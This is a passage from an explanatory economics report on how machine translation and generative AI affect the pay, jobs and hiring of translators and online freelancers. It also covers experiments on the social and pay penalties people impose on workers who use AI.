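Some pay cuts have been much deeper. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, Czech subtitle translator Petr Čermoch said a big agency used to offer $5 per minute of video and cut this to $1.50 for post-editing. A translator would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same hourly pay.

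### Who pays for a bad draft

Translators paid by the word earn no more when a bad machine draft takes longer to correct. In Terribile's data, post-editing speeds varied much more than ordinary translation speeds. From English to Polish, post-editing looked 18 per cent faster on average, but only because of a few extremely fast jobs, some of which were probably recording errors. In the other 89 per cent of jobs, it was 4 per cent slower.

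Hourly billing would pass this risk to the client. Of 81 Belgian freelancers who gave a preference, 59 wanted to charge by the hour for post-editing, but agencies usually paid by the word. Agencies also commonly took a further discount for sentences that resembled earlier translations.

Swiss freelancers do more of their post-editing for direct clients, and mostly bill those clients by the hour. They charged an average of about €99 an hour, much the same as for revising a human translation. Only 25 people reported this rate, and Swiss pay is generally high. Still, the rate suggests that post-editing is cheap in Belgium partly because of how agencies buy it.

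Some agencies pay translators by the number of characters they change. Terribile calls this unfair because the number of changes turned out to be a poor guide to how long a job took. Paying this way also gives translators a reason to make unnecessary changes.

### Why buyers pay so little for checking

Suppose a lease requires the tenant to repair the roof, but the machine's English version says the tenant may repair it. Clumsy grammar would have warned the reader that something was wrong, but this sentence reads well. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare it with the original and understand what the difference means in a lease.

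Fixing a mistake in machine output may change only one word. A client who cannot read the original can't tell careful checking from careless checking, because the document looks just as good either way. This makes it hard for a careful translator to charge more. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) argues that the market treats correction as work almost anyone could do, although finding errors in fluent text takes skill and time. The position paper draws partly on interviews with freelancers, so it does not measure how much translators are underpaid.

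Autor and Thompson's model suggests better pay for post-editors, since the job still contains a task that takes expertise. But the model assumes that a worker who cannot do one of the tasks produces nothing of use, whereas a weak post-editor produces something the client may well accept. People can therefore get the work with less skill than before, even where doing it properly takes as much skill as it did. The Financial Times reports that many experienced translators refuse post-editing and that less skilled people are taking their place.

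Part of the discount is still justified, because the translator now adds only the improvement on a nearly free draft. Checking is underpriced only where mistakes cost more than the client realises. The quality of post-edited text is also uncertain. TranslateMedia had a second linguist revise every text, and these revisers worked 38 per cent faster on post-edited texts than on human translations. Terribile could not tell whether this was because the post-edited texts were better or because the revisers were less careful with them.

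### Machine translation and translators' jobs

The strongest evidence on employment is *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025), which compares 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became available as a phone app. Translator employment did worse in places where people used Google Translate more. In an essay for Convoco, a forum for public debate, Frey and Llanos-Paredes put the total effect at about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023.

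Translators might have been losing work for some other reason in places where people used Google Translate heavily. To address this, Llanos-Paredes and Frey also used an instrumental variable, a source of differences in Google Translate use that should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. They also ran placebo tests, checking for an effect where there should be none. Both methods supported the result. Demand for workers who knew Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German also fell.

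Employers mostly created fewer new translation jobs rather than cutting existing ones. According to the Financial Times, the number of American translators and interpreters rose steeply until around 2010, then grew very slowly. Michigan Public (2024) reported in June 2024 that the predicted mass loss of translator jobs had still not happened. The Financial Times now finds that translators' share of American employment has fallen almost 20 per cent from its peak. Freelancers have probably done worse, and translation is the most exposed category of work on the online marketplace Upwork.

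For a while, the industry's revenue held up better than its employment. In the United States, revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, though consumer prices rose faster. In China, the industry's output fell in 2025, but 樊 reports that the official figure excludes technology companies that sell AI translation. Some of the missing revenue may have moved to those companies.

### What translators report

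Recent surveys of translators differ in whom they reached:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Language Industry Survey, 2025 | 654 freelancers in 42 countries | 23% considering leaving the profession; 57% earning enough from freelancing |
| Belgium, summer 2024 | 176 freelancers, 68% of them in a professional association | 38% satisfied with their income, 49% dissatisfied |
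| Switzerland, winter 2024–25 | 194 freelancers, 64% of them in a professional association | 60% satisfied with their income, 27% dissatisfied |
| Quebec, late 2025 | 175 complete answers from about 2,750 association members invited | 29% thinking of leaving because of AI |

The Quebec figures come from *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026), and the others come from Girletti and Lefer. Only 21 per cent of the Belgians who post-edited for agencies were satisfied with their pay for it, the lowest figure in that survey.

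None of these surveys used a random sample. Worried translators may be more likely to answer a survey about AI or pay, while those who have already left the trade mostly don't answer. Results were more positive in another 2024 survey, by the European Language Council, in which about 70 per cent of the 600 respondents, mostly freelancers, said their rates had risen or stayed the same.

A translator's income can fall even if their rates stay the same. A translator may charge €0.10 per word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing. If half their work shifts from translation to post-editing, their average price falls to €0.08. In Quebec, more translators agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted towards post-editing.

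The Quebec survey is also relevant to the supply of future experts. Of the 48 respondents who could supervise student placements, nearly half said AI had made them less willing, or no longer willing, to do so.

### Official pay figures

Translators' pay in the United States has slowly fallen relative to pay in other occupations. The median translator or interpreter earned $60,170 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Wagedex, a site that compiles the official tables, calculates that this was 16.1 per cent more than in 2019, while pay in the median occupation rose by 24.5 per cent. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter over those six years, so translators' real pay fell by roughly 7 per cent.

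Measured pay growth depends a good deal on the starting year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded median pay of only $49,110 in May 2021, and the median has since grown by 22.5 per cent, slightly more than prices. So these figures show no collapse in pay since ChatGPT appeared.

The figures also leave out many of the people most likely to have lost income, because they cover only employees. Slator, a news site for the language industry, reports that self-employed people held nearly a third of the 78,300 translating and interpreting jobs in 2023. The figures also combine translators with interpreters, who work with speech.

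### Legal, literary and spoken work

Legal translation has some protection. Chemjobber (2023), a blog about jobs in chemistry, quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found a robust market for it because mistakes can be expensive and some courts and government agencies require an expert human translator to sign off. Like London's taxi licence, this requirement reserves work for qualified people. GTS Translation reports that legal and medical specialists have resisted pressure on prices better than other translators, and that about half the translators it surveyed give no discount for post-editing. GTS sells translation, so it is a weak source on this, but its finding about specialists is plausible. Certification alone offers less security. More than 90 per cent of the Quebec respondents who described their status were certified translators.

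Literary translators were poorly paid before generative AI. Publishers Weekly cites a 2022 survey by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, in which the average rate was 13 cents a word and the largest group earned 10 cents or less. Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, says no proper publisher prints raw machine translation. Even if he is right, a publisher could still pay a translator to correct machine output instead of producing a new translation.

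Demand for interpreting also remains strong. In the Chinese industry report that Peng cites, 73 per cent of buyers of language services wanted in-person interpreting and 60 per cent wanted written translation. But interpreters aren't necessarily well paid. Lingua Media Connect's *What does Translation and Interpreting Studies know about the economic lived realities* (2026) cites a British survey of 381 interpreters who worked mainly for the Ministry of Justice. In the year to March 2024, 47 per cent of them earned less than £10,000 before tax, though some presumably worked part-time.

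Growth in the total amount of translation may not help translators much. Suppose the number of words people want translated doubles from 100 million to 200 million, but the share translators handle falls from all of them to 40 per cent, or 80 million words. If they post-edit these words 66 per cent faster than they used to translate, the work takes less than half as many hours as before.

### What cheap translation gave its users

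Most of the benefit of machine translation probably went to people who would never have hired a translator. Belgian freelancers charge direct clients an average of €0.12 a word, so translating a 2,000-word set of instructions costs €240. A small exporter willing to pay only €50 used to go without. With free translation software, the exporter gains up to €50 of consumer surplus, less the cost of any mistakes, and no translator loses a sale.

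There are few measurements of this gain. *Not lost in translation*, a working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects machine translation to help people communicate across languages, but warns that inaccurate output can do harm. Google's translation of a Chinese patent gave Chemjobber's author most of the information needed, but the author had to search the text character by character to find the key detail.

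## Freelancers on online marketplaces: what clients now pay for

Upwork and Freelancer.com are websites where clients hire freelancers for short jobs, such as writing a product description or a few pages of code. Upwork offers about a hundred kinds of work, including translation. Clients choose among strangers based on their profiles, reviews and prices, and often a short letter about the job. The sites record whom each client hired, so economists can check whether clients have become less willing to pay for skill since AI tools became common.

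### When it matters less who does the job

Karl Marx argued in 1849 that once anyone can do a job, competition among workers pushes down its pay. *The Commoditization of Labor* (Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2026) turns this idea into a formal model that treats a job as a set of tasks, some dependent on the worker's know-how and others on the employer's technology. For example, the quality of handmade coffee depends on the barista's skill, but an automatic espresso machine makes the same cup whoever presses the button. Such standardisation differs from automation because the employer still needs a person for every task.

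In the model, a job's output is z^s × w^(1−s), where z is the quality of the employer's technology, w is the worker's know-how and s is the share of tasks that the employer has standardised. The table shows the output of two workers when z is 4:

| Share of tasks standardised | Output with know-how of 4 | Output with know-how of 1 | Stronger worker's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 300% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 100% |
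| 0.9 | 4 | 3.5 | 15% |

The stronger worker still produces as much as before, but an employer who once had reason to pay that worker up to four times as much as a weaker one now has reason to pay only about 15 per cent more.

Standardisation can also lower the pay of everyone in the job. An employer who can accept almost anybody fills an empty post quickly, so the employer loses less when a worker leaves, and the worker has less bargaining power. In the model, the wage is what the worker could expect without the job plus a fixed share of the surplus, the output left after subtracting what each side could expect without the other.

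Suppose that share is one half and a job produces $100 a day. The worker could expect $40 a day from looking for other work, and the empty post is worth $20 a day to the employer. That leaves a surplus of $40, so the wage is $60. If standardisation raises output to $110 and the value of the empty post to $50, the surplus shrinks to $20 and the wage falls to $50.

This result depends on three assumptions. An empty post keeps its value, as a shop does after a cashier quits. Setting up a new post is expensive, because otherwise new employers would compete that value away. Workers and employers take time to find each other, which gives employers some power over wages. When Fukui and colleagues remove the value of an empty post, standardisation raises the labour share instead of lowering it.

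The wage cut also applies only at employers that have good technology and standardise more than others. If all employers are identical and all standardise, workers keep the same share of output, because a worker at McDonald's can find a job at Burger King as easily as McDonald's can find a replacement.

### The evidence from shops and warehouses

Fukui and colleagues support the model with evidence from large service companies, not from generative AI. They cite a survey of retail warehouses in which a system of spoken instructions cut training time from two or three weeks to two or three days. At American retailers, output per worker has grown strongly while wages have grown slowly. Low-wage service industries have also kept adding jobs, so weak demand for workers does not explain the low pay.

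The largest American firms paid almost 60 per cent more than firms with up to ten employees in the 1980s, but only about 20 per cent more in the 2010s. In Fukui and colleagues' model, this premium falls from over 50 per cent to about 30 per cent when the largest firms standardise more of their work. The model implies that if large firms had grown only because their technology was better, the premium would have grown, because they would have had to raise pay to attract staff.

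Large firms also spend less per hire. In surveys by an association of personnel managers, firms with more than 5,000 employees spent about a third as much as firms with fewer than 100. But the respondents were not a random sample, and nobody directly measured how standardised the jobs at their firms were. The model is a plausible explanation for these patterns, although other causes, such as weaker unions, could also have lowered pay at large firms.

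The wage argument fits freelance marketplaces poorly, because a client who needs one logo has no long-term job to fill and new clients can join at any time. The first part of the theory applies more easily. If AI narrows the gap between weak and strong freelancers, as it did among call-centre agents, clients have less reason to pay extra for a strong one and should choose more by price.

### Skill and price on Upwork

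*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) tests this prediction, building on two earlier studies of online marketplaces. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found that ChatGPT reduced the number of jobs clients posted for work that was easy to automate. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost work and earnings after the new tools appeared, and that top freelancers lost the most. This fits the theory, but the study did not examine whether clients had switched to cheaper freelancers.

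Siddiq and Zhang collected Upwork profiles in March 2026 and kept the 49,610 freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022. These freelancers had 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026, although in an average quarter about half had none.

Siddiq and Zhang score each category of work for AI exposure, based on the tasks that a language model could cut to half the time or less. Translation scored highest, at 0.8, followed by article writing at 0.62, accounting at 0.20, most software development at 0.05 and graphic design at zero. Using difference-in-differences, they estimate that contracts in the most exposed categories fell by 7.0 per cent relative to unexposed ones after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

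To see what predicted a freelancer's success, they divided the information in each profile into four groups: self-description, credentials (such as education and past jobs), reputation on Upwork, and hourly price. They converted the text into numbers, much as Autor and Thompson did with job tasks, and used the profile information to predict every freelancer's contracts in each quarter. They calculated how much each group contributed by comparing predictions from all 16 combinations of the groups.

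An example with only two groups shows how the calculation works. Suppose the average freelancer gets 2 contracts a quarter. For one translator, the model predicts 4 from reputation alone, 3 from price alone and 6 from both. Reputation adds 2 contracts to the prediction when it is added first and 3 when it is added after price, so its average contribution is 2.5. Price adds 1 when it is added first and 2 when it is added after reputation, for an average of 1.5. The two contributions add up to 4, the difference between this translator's prediction of 6 and the average of 2.

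| Most exposed work compared with unexposed work | Since ChatGPT's release | Last year of data |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

The last two rows also describe predicted contracts. The skill signals of the most exposed freelancers now predict 7.8 per cent fewer contracts than before, relative to those of unexposed freelancers. This figure doesn't measure the change in how much attention clients give to skill.

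### What the Upwork figures can show

Much of the decline in the skill signals follows automatically from the loss of work. The contributions of the three kinds of skill signal and of price must add up to a freelancer's total predicted demand. When translators get fewer contracts, words that identify somebody as a translator will therefore predict less demand, even if clients choose among translators exactly as before. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the overall decline is mechanical, but they give more weight to the fact that all three kinds of skill signal decline while the contribution of price rises.

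But the price result could also arise without any change specific to exposed work. In the main analysis, each quarter's model gives price the same weight in every category, so if clients across Upwork turned to cheaper freelancers, the model would predict more work in categories where freelancers charge less. A more flexible model gave similar results, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Price's contribution had also begun to shift before ChatGPT's release, though the earlier shifts averaged only about a seventh of the later effect.

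Siddiq and Zhang saw the profiles only once, in March 2026. They could reconstruct a freelancer's earlier reviews, but not an earlier self-description or posted price, so a translator who halved their rate in 2025 appears in the 2021 data at the lower rate. The resulting error may be small for most freelancers, because their posted rates in 2026 closely match what they earned per hour before ChatGPT. Freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026 are missing from the data, and they may include some of those who lost the most work.

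A second test compares freelancers with each other more directly. Before ChatGPT's release, freelancers with strong skill signals won more contracts than those with weak ones. Afterwards, this lead shrank by about 6 per cent more in the work most exposed to AI than in unexposed work, and by about 10 per cent more in the last year of data. Demand also shifted from more expensive to cheaper freelancers, by about 3 per cent over the whole period, which could easily be chance, and by about 8 per cent in the last year.

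The theory predicts these changes, but the evidence for them is not strong. Siddiq and Zhang tested them by randomly reassigning the exposure scores among the 102 kinds of work 2,000 times. For the whole period, 35 per cent of the random assignments produced a change in the skill gap at least as large as the real one, and 41 per cent did so for the price gap. For the last year, the figures were 17 and 12 per cent. Both changes appeared together, in the predicted direction and at least as large as the real ones, in 4.4 per cent of the random assignments for the whole period and 0.5 per cent for the last year.

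The exposure scores measure what a language model can do with text, so graphic designers count as unexposed even though AI can also produce images. If clients have become less willing to pay for skilled designers too, comparing translators with designers understates the effect of AI.

### Why a good cover letter used to matter

A client may also stop paying for skill because it has become harder to recognise. On Freelancer.com, applicants name a price and write a short letter. The letter is useful to the client only because it can show that the applicant has read the job description and understood the problem.

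The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how such a signal can work. Everyone wants to look able, so a signal is informative only if able people find it easier to produce. A programmer who understands a job can quickly write something specific about it, while a weaker programmer would need longer and may prefer to send every client the same letter.

In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model grade application letters on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the job post and understood how complex the task was. Scores ran from 0 to 18, and near-copies of an applicant's other letters got no credit for being tailored to the job.

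Before ChatGPT, an application letter one standard deviation better raised the applicant's chance of winning the job as much as asking for $26 less, when the average applicant asked for $149. Clients had good reason to value these letters. Applicants who spent longer on an application wrote more specific letters, and those who wrote more specific letters were more likely, if hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. On average, applicants took only about a minute and a half to read the post and write the letter.

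In April 2023 Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes an applicant's letter in one click. Letters written with it scored an average of 11.9 in the later part of the study, while letters from before ChatGPT averaged 5.2. From late March 2024, clients valued a letter one standard deviation better only about as much as a $15 lower price. Letter quality also no longer predicted how well the freelancer would do the job. Among letters written with the tool, those that applicants spent longer on had lower scores.

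The letters' scores varied more than before, so clients could still tell a specific letter from a vague one. But they could no longer learn much about the applicant from the difference.

### Those who still wrote their own letters

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied the same tool in 5.8 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. Clients could not see who had used it. Only freelancers on more expensive membership plans had access, so the paper could estimate the tool's effect with difference-in-differences.

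Access to the tool raised the match between the important words in a freelancer's letter and those in the job description by about 19 per cent on average, even though many freelancers with access rarely used it. Those whose earlier letters were the least specific gained the most, another case of a tool helping weaker performers more. Access may also have slightly raised the chance that a client would start a private conversation with the applicant, but this result depends too much on the statistical assumptions to be reliable.

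Across the marketplace, letters lost much of their power to predict these conversations:

| Applications or clients | Change in the link between a specific letter and a conversation with the client |
|---|---|
| All applications | −52% |
| Letters written with the tool | −70% |
| Letters written without the tool | −36% |
| Clients who had hired before the tool appeared | −51% |
| Clients who had not | −29% |

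Freelancers who still wrote their own letters therefore lost some of the benefit too, presumably because clients could not be sure who had written them. The change was larger among experienced clients, which suggests they noticed that job-specific letters had become easier to produce. These figures compare all applications before and after the tool appeared, with no unaffected group for comparison, so some of the decline may have come from GPT-4, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier.

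Clients relied more on a freelancer's reputation on the site, which was harder to fake. The link between reputation and the chance of a conversation became 22 per cent stronger, but the link between reputation and a job offer did not change. In Galdin and Silbert's estimates, reputation also carried more weight in hiring after ChatGPT than before.

Some freelancers still edited the tool's letters. More than three-quarters of these letters were sent within a minute, but people who had previously written job-specific letters tended to spend longer editing. When the same freelancer took about three minutes longer between clicking the tool's button and applying, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, which is a large difference given an average chance of only 0.44 per cent. Cui and colleagues do not claim that the editing caused the extra offers, because freelancers may take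 more trouble over jobs that suit them.

### Who loses when the signal fails

Able freelancers with few reviews are the obvious losers. Unlike an established programmer with 50 satisfied clients, a newcomer used to have little except the cover letter to show their ability. Newcomers also face more competition. The average coding job in Galdin and Silbert's data attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and the share from people with no previous job on the site rose from 13 to 21 per cent.

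Galdin and Silbert estimated the wider loss with a simulation. They first built a model of the market before ChatGPT and used freelancers' prices and the time they spent on applications to infer how able they were and how much the work cost them. They then removed the letters from the model, so that clients could judge applicants only by price and visible characteristics such as reputation:

| Outcome in the simulation | Change without informative letters |
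|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of freelancers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Freelancers' total gain from the market | −4% |
| Clients' total gain from the market | up by less than 1% |

Without letters, freelancers compete more on price. The most able tend to lose that competition because taking on a job costs them somewhat more, perhaps because they have better alternatives. Reviews and other visible characteristics do little to help, since they explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability estimated with the model. Clients get weaker freelancers but pay less, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

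Nobody has observed these changes in hiring. The estimates also rely on the time people put into applications as a sign of ability. If some applicants spend longer on a letter only because they have more free time, the model overstates how much clients used to learn from letters. In the actual marketplace, Cui and colleagues found no clear change in the share of jobs filled, the prices freelancers asked or the wages they received. Their data cover only the first five months after the tool appeared.

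### Less valuable, or harder to see?

Strong freelancers could lose their advantage for two reasons. AI may have made freelancers' work more alike, as in the commoditisation theory, or it may have made only their applications more alike. In both cases, clients may stop paying extra for strong freelancers. But in the first case they get nearly the same work from a cheaper freelancer, while in the second they get worse work and may not find out until later.

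Siddiq and Zhang favour the first explanation because credentials and self-descriptions both lost predictive power, and AI cannot give a freelancer a degree or a past employer. This is not a good argument, because credentials lost predictive power partly because they also show a freelancer's occupation. A degree in translation identifies somebody as a translator, and demand for translators fell.

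The studies of Freelancer.com don't show the increase in price sensitivity that the theory predicts. Galdin and Silbert, with data to 2024, estimate that clients were about as sensitive to price after ChatGPT as before. Cui and colleagues, with data to 2023, also found no significant change. The shift towards cheaper freelancers on Upwork is clearest later, in the year to March 2026. Clients may have needed time to learn that a cheaper freelancer with AI was good enough, or AI may have had to improve first.

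The quality of the finished work would be better evidence. Freelancers completed almost the same share of coding jobs after ChatGPT's release as before, so clients do not seem to have suffered much from losing the signal. But completion is a crude measure of quality, because a client may accept and pay for a website that a better programmer would have built to last longer. AI may also have helped weaker freelancers finish jobs they would once have abandoned, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

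### Larger projects at similar hourly rates

Some clients now want help with AI itself. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, by staff at OpenAI and Upwork, compares AI-related job posts with other posts for the same kind of work in the same month. A post counts as AI-related if the client asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or wants someone to improve AI output.

Fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent higher for AI-related posts. Hourly rates were only about 1.5 per cent higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days. If an ordinary contract pays $2,000 (50 hours at $40), a comparable AI-related one would pay about $2,860 (70.5 hours at about $40.60). That is 43 per cent more, almost entirely because of the extra hours.

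Clients therefore seem to be buying larger projects from these freelancers without paying much more per hour. For example, an AI-related post might combine AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics. Earlier Upwork research found that simple tasks done with AI had become more common but paid less, while demand was growing for complex work that includes reviewing and correcting AI output. Translators often earn less per word for such correction than for the translation work it replaced.

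These comparisons do not show that AI raised anyone's income. Clients who ask for AI skills may have larger projects for other reasons, and a longer contract leaves the freelancer less time for other clients. OpenAI and Upwork also have an interest in showing that AI creates freelance work.

But the same report shows that posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Writing is also one of the main things people use ChatGPT for. Content writing made up 14.5 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations in the sample but only 1.3 per cent of recent Upwork posts. The share of posts for video and animation, which people rarely do in ChatGPT, grew by about a third between early 2023 and late 2025.

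Of 63 kinds of work, 43 either lost share and were relatively common in ChatGPT use or gained share and were relatively rare there. The other 20 did not fit this pattern, so clients were not simply replacing freelancers with ChatGPT wherever they could. The report also cites Yiu and colleagues (2026), who found that freelancers more exposed to AI moved away from their old fields and bid for more valuable contracts, although specialised knowledge made the move harder for some.

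### Projects that AI can finish alone

In all of these studies the client still hires a person. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests whether AI agents could do the work instead. It gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When the index was introduced, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its own model Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent.

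All the hiring data described above therefore come from a time when AI alone was a much weaker alternative to hiring a freelancer. On projects where AI now matches a professional, even a highly skilled freelancer adds almost nothing. On other projects, a freelancer may add as much as before, but the client doesn't know in advance which projects those are.

Suppose a company pays freelancers $500 a project for 100 projects a year, or $50,000 in total. It then starts trying AI first on every project, at $10 each, and gets 41 good results. If its staff can tell which results are good, the company hires freelancers only for the other 59 projects. Its total spending falls to $30,500, and freelancers' income from the company falls by 41 per cent to $29,500, although it still pays them $500 a project.

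If the staff cannot tell good results from bad ones, the company might pay a freelancer $100 to check each AI attempt. Its total cost rises to $40,500, still less than before it used AI. Freelancers earn $39,500, including $10,000 for checking, so their earnings fall by 21 per cent instead of 41. At these prices, the company would have to commission about 27 per cent more projects for freelancers to earn as much as before.

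## Experiments on how people value work done with AI

Clients on online marketplaces often don't know how a freelancer produced the work. In an experiment, researchers can show people the same work and vary whether they say the worker used AI. In most of these experiments, people think less of the worker when told about AI use, and in several they also pay less.

### Lower pay for workers who use AI

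*The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies with 4,956 participants, who consistently set lower pay for workers who had used AI than for workers who had not. The result held across different tasks, kinds of employment and forms of payment, and regardless of how good participants thought the work was. It also held in both hypothetical cases and ones where participants set real payments for gig workers.

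Kim and colleagues trace the lower pay to people's beliefs that workers who use AI made less effort and had less agency. Agency here means being the source of the main intellectual or creative contribution. A copywriter who thinks up a slogan and has AI adapt it for ten advertisements has more agency than one who asks AI for the slogan and adapts it by hand, even if the second spends longer on the job.

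Workers who kept creative control of the core task recovered most of the lost pay, so agency seems to matter a lot. Contracts that barred pay cuts also reduced the loss. Freelancers, who usually agree a new price for each job, have less of this protection than salaried employees.

### Lazier and less competent

Colleagues and managers may also think less of a worker who uses AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments that tested this, and Dolan (2025) describes them in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

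In the first experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either generative AI or an ordinary software dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to say which tool they had used. The second experiment suggests that their concern was justified. In it, 1,215 people read about fictional employees and rated those helped by AI as lazier, less competent and less independent than those helped by a colleague or by nobody. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference.

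In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well the chosen candidate had done a visual task. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users preferred candidates who did.

The fourth experiment, with 1,006 people, compared a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, with a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Evaluators who did not use AI tended to see AI users as lazy and therefore less suited to the job, especially if it was manual. For the digital task, the penalty disappeared, and AI users seemed slightly better suited to it. All four experiments measured first impressions of strangers, so a manager who has watched someone work hard for years may react differently on learning that they use AI.

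*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) also found that the task matters. People were much less critical of someone who used AI to write code or organise a schedule than of someone who used it for a social task. People see effort in a social task as a sign of caring, so someone who uses AI to save effort seems to care less.

### Effort as a guide to quality

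People tend to assume that work is better if it took more time and effort, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a paper on freelancers who use AI, gives this heuristic as one reason people value AI-assisted work less.

Judging work by how long it took is reasonable when the buyer cannot assess its quality directly. A client who cannot read the original of a translation has some reason to trust ten hours of work more than one. But this assumes that careful work usually takes longer, and a good AI tool weakens that connection. A patent lawyer with an AI assistant may produce a better draft in less time.

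People also care about effort for reasons of fairness, even when it doesn't indicate quality. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) had workers count small pictures in five grids for a bonus of 20 pence per correct answer. Some workers could press a button to see an AI's answer, which was always right. The researchers then gave 491 people in Britain 40 pence each and let them spend it on destroying the bonuses of workers with perfect scores. Each penny spent destroyed five pence, and the spender gained nothing.

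On average, they destroyed 36 pence of a £1 bonus, at a cost of about 7 pence, when the worker had used AI for all five grids. The more grids a worker had solved with AI, the more they destroyed.

Workers who reported using no AI lost more than workers whose records showed they had used none, presumably because people suspected them of lying. An honest worker therefore gains less from claiming to have done the work unaided than from having proof.

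This is an extreme case, because counting pictures takes almost nothing but effort, and a worker who presses the button contributes nothing else. Each participant also made 13 decisions about workers who used AI to different degrees, which may have suggested that they should treat these workers differently.

### Is the penalty a mistake?

The argument that workers who rely on AI should be paid less because their marginal contribution may be smaller does not explain why two workers who deliver equally good work should get different pay. Suppose two illustrators deliver equally good drawings, one made by hand and the other with AI. Both have added the same amount to what the client could have got from the tool alone, so the tool's availability is a reason to pay both of them less than before.

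Paying less for work done with AI could still be reasonable if the client learns something from hearing that AI was used. A client who had assumed that only a trained person could make such a drawing may now look for a cheaper supplier. As clients find out what the tool can do, the gap should close because pay for drawing by hand falls too. AI use may also be a clue to how good the worker is without it, which matters if AI cannot do the next job. And a client who pays for time has a reason to pay less for a job that took an hour instead of a day.

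Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, removed most of these reasons. He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, for $10 each, to sort images into categories with the help of AI recommendations. The best performers could return to do the same job for $20, and an evaluator helped choose them. All the workers knew that the evaluator had been told to judge only how accurate they would be next time with the same AI.

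| | Evaluator sees accuracy only | Evaluator also sees AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed to match the AI | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers who knew that the evaluator would see their AI use followed the AI less and made more mistakes as a result. Telling them that the evaluator knew about their good record on Upwork did not change this. They seem to have worried mostly about looking unsure of their own judgement.

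Almog then had returning workers evaluate one another. Each evaluator's pay depended on the future accuracy of the worker they were paired with, and rating a worker higher made that pairing more likely. Evaluators still gave lower ratings for using AI. Following three more of the AI's recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. This looks like a mistake, because workers would have the same AI in the next job, so their ability without it hardly mattered, and evaluators could already see how accurate each worker was with it.

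The hiring managers in Reif and colleagues' third experiment also had money at stake. For the same task, managers who used AI preferred the opposite kind of candidate from managers who didn't, so at least one group was probably judging by its own habits. These two experiments suggest that much of the penalty does not come from reasonable guesses about a stranger's ability, though some of it may.

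### Does the penalty fade as AI use becomes normal?

The best evidence comes from two experiments with software engineers. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, in which engineers at a large Chinese technology company reviewed identical code. They rated the programmer's competence 9 per cent lower when they believed the programmer had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

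*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier experiment, nearly all of the penalty for using AI came from engineers who had not adopted it themselves. Only 41 per cent of the engineers in that experiment had adopted AI, and they showed almost no bias. Butler and colleagues ran a similar test in late 2025 with 447 engineers at Microsoft, 97.8 per cent of whom used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly chosen labels for the programmer's rank and use of AI.

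The AI label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or the programmer, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one in China. But the label was in a short note above the code, so some engineers may have missed it. They mentioned AI in 12 per cent of their comments on code with the AI label and 3 per cent of those on code without it. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in finding no stigma against people who use them.

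The same engineers still rated identical code as worse, and its author as less skilled, when the label gave the author a junior rank. Their ratings no longer depended on whether the author had used AI.

Butler and colleagues also cite evidence that the penalty for using AI may not disappear completely. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people trusted workers less if the workers disclosed using AI. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology. Nobody seems to have repeated the pay experiments in a workplace where almost everyone uses AI.

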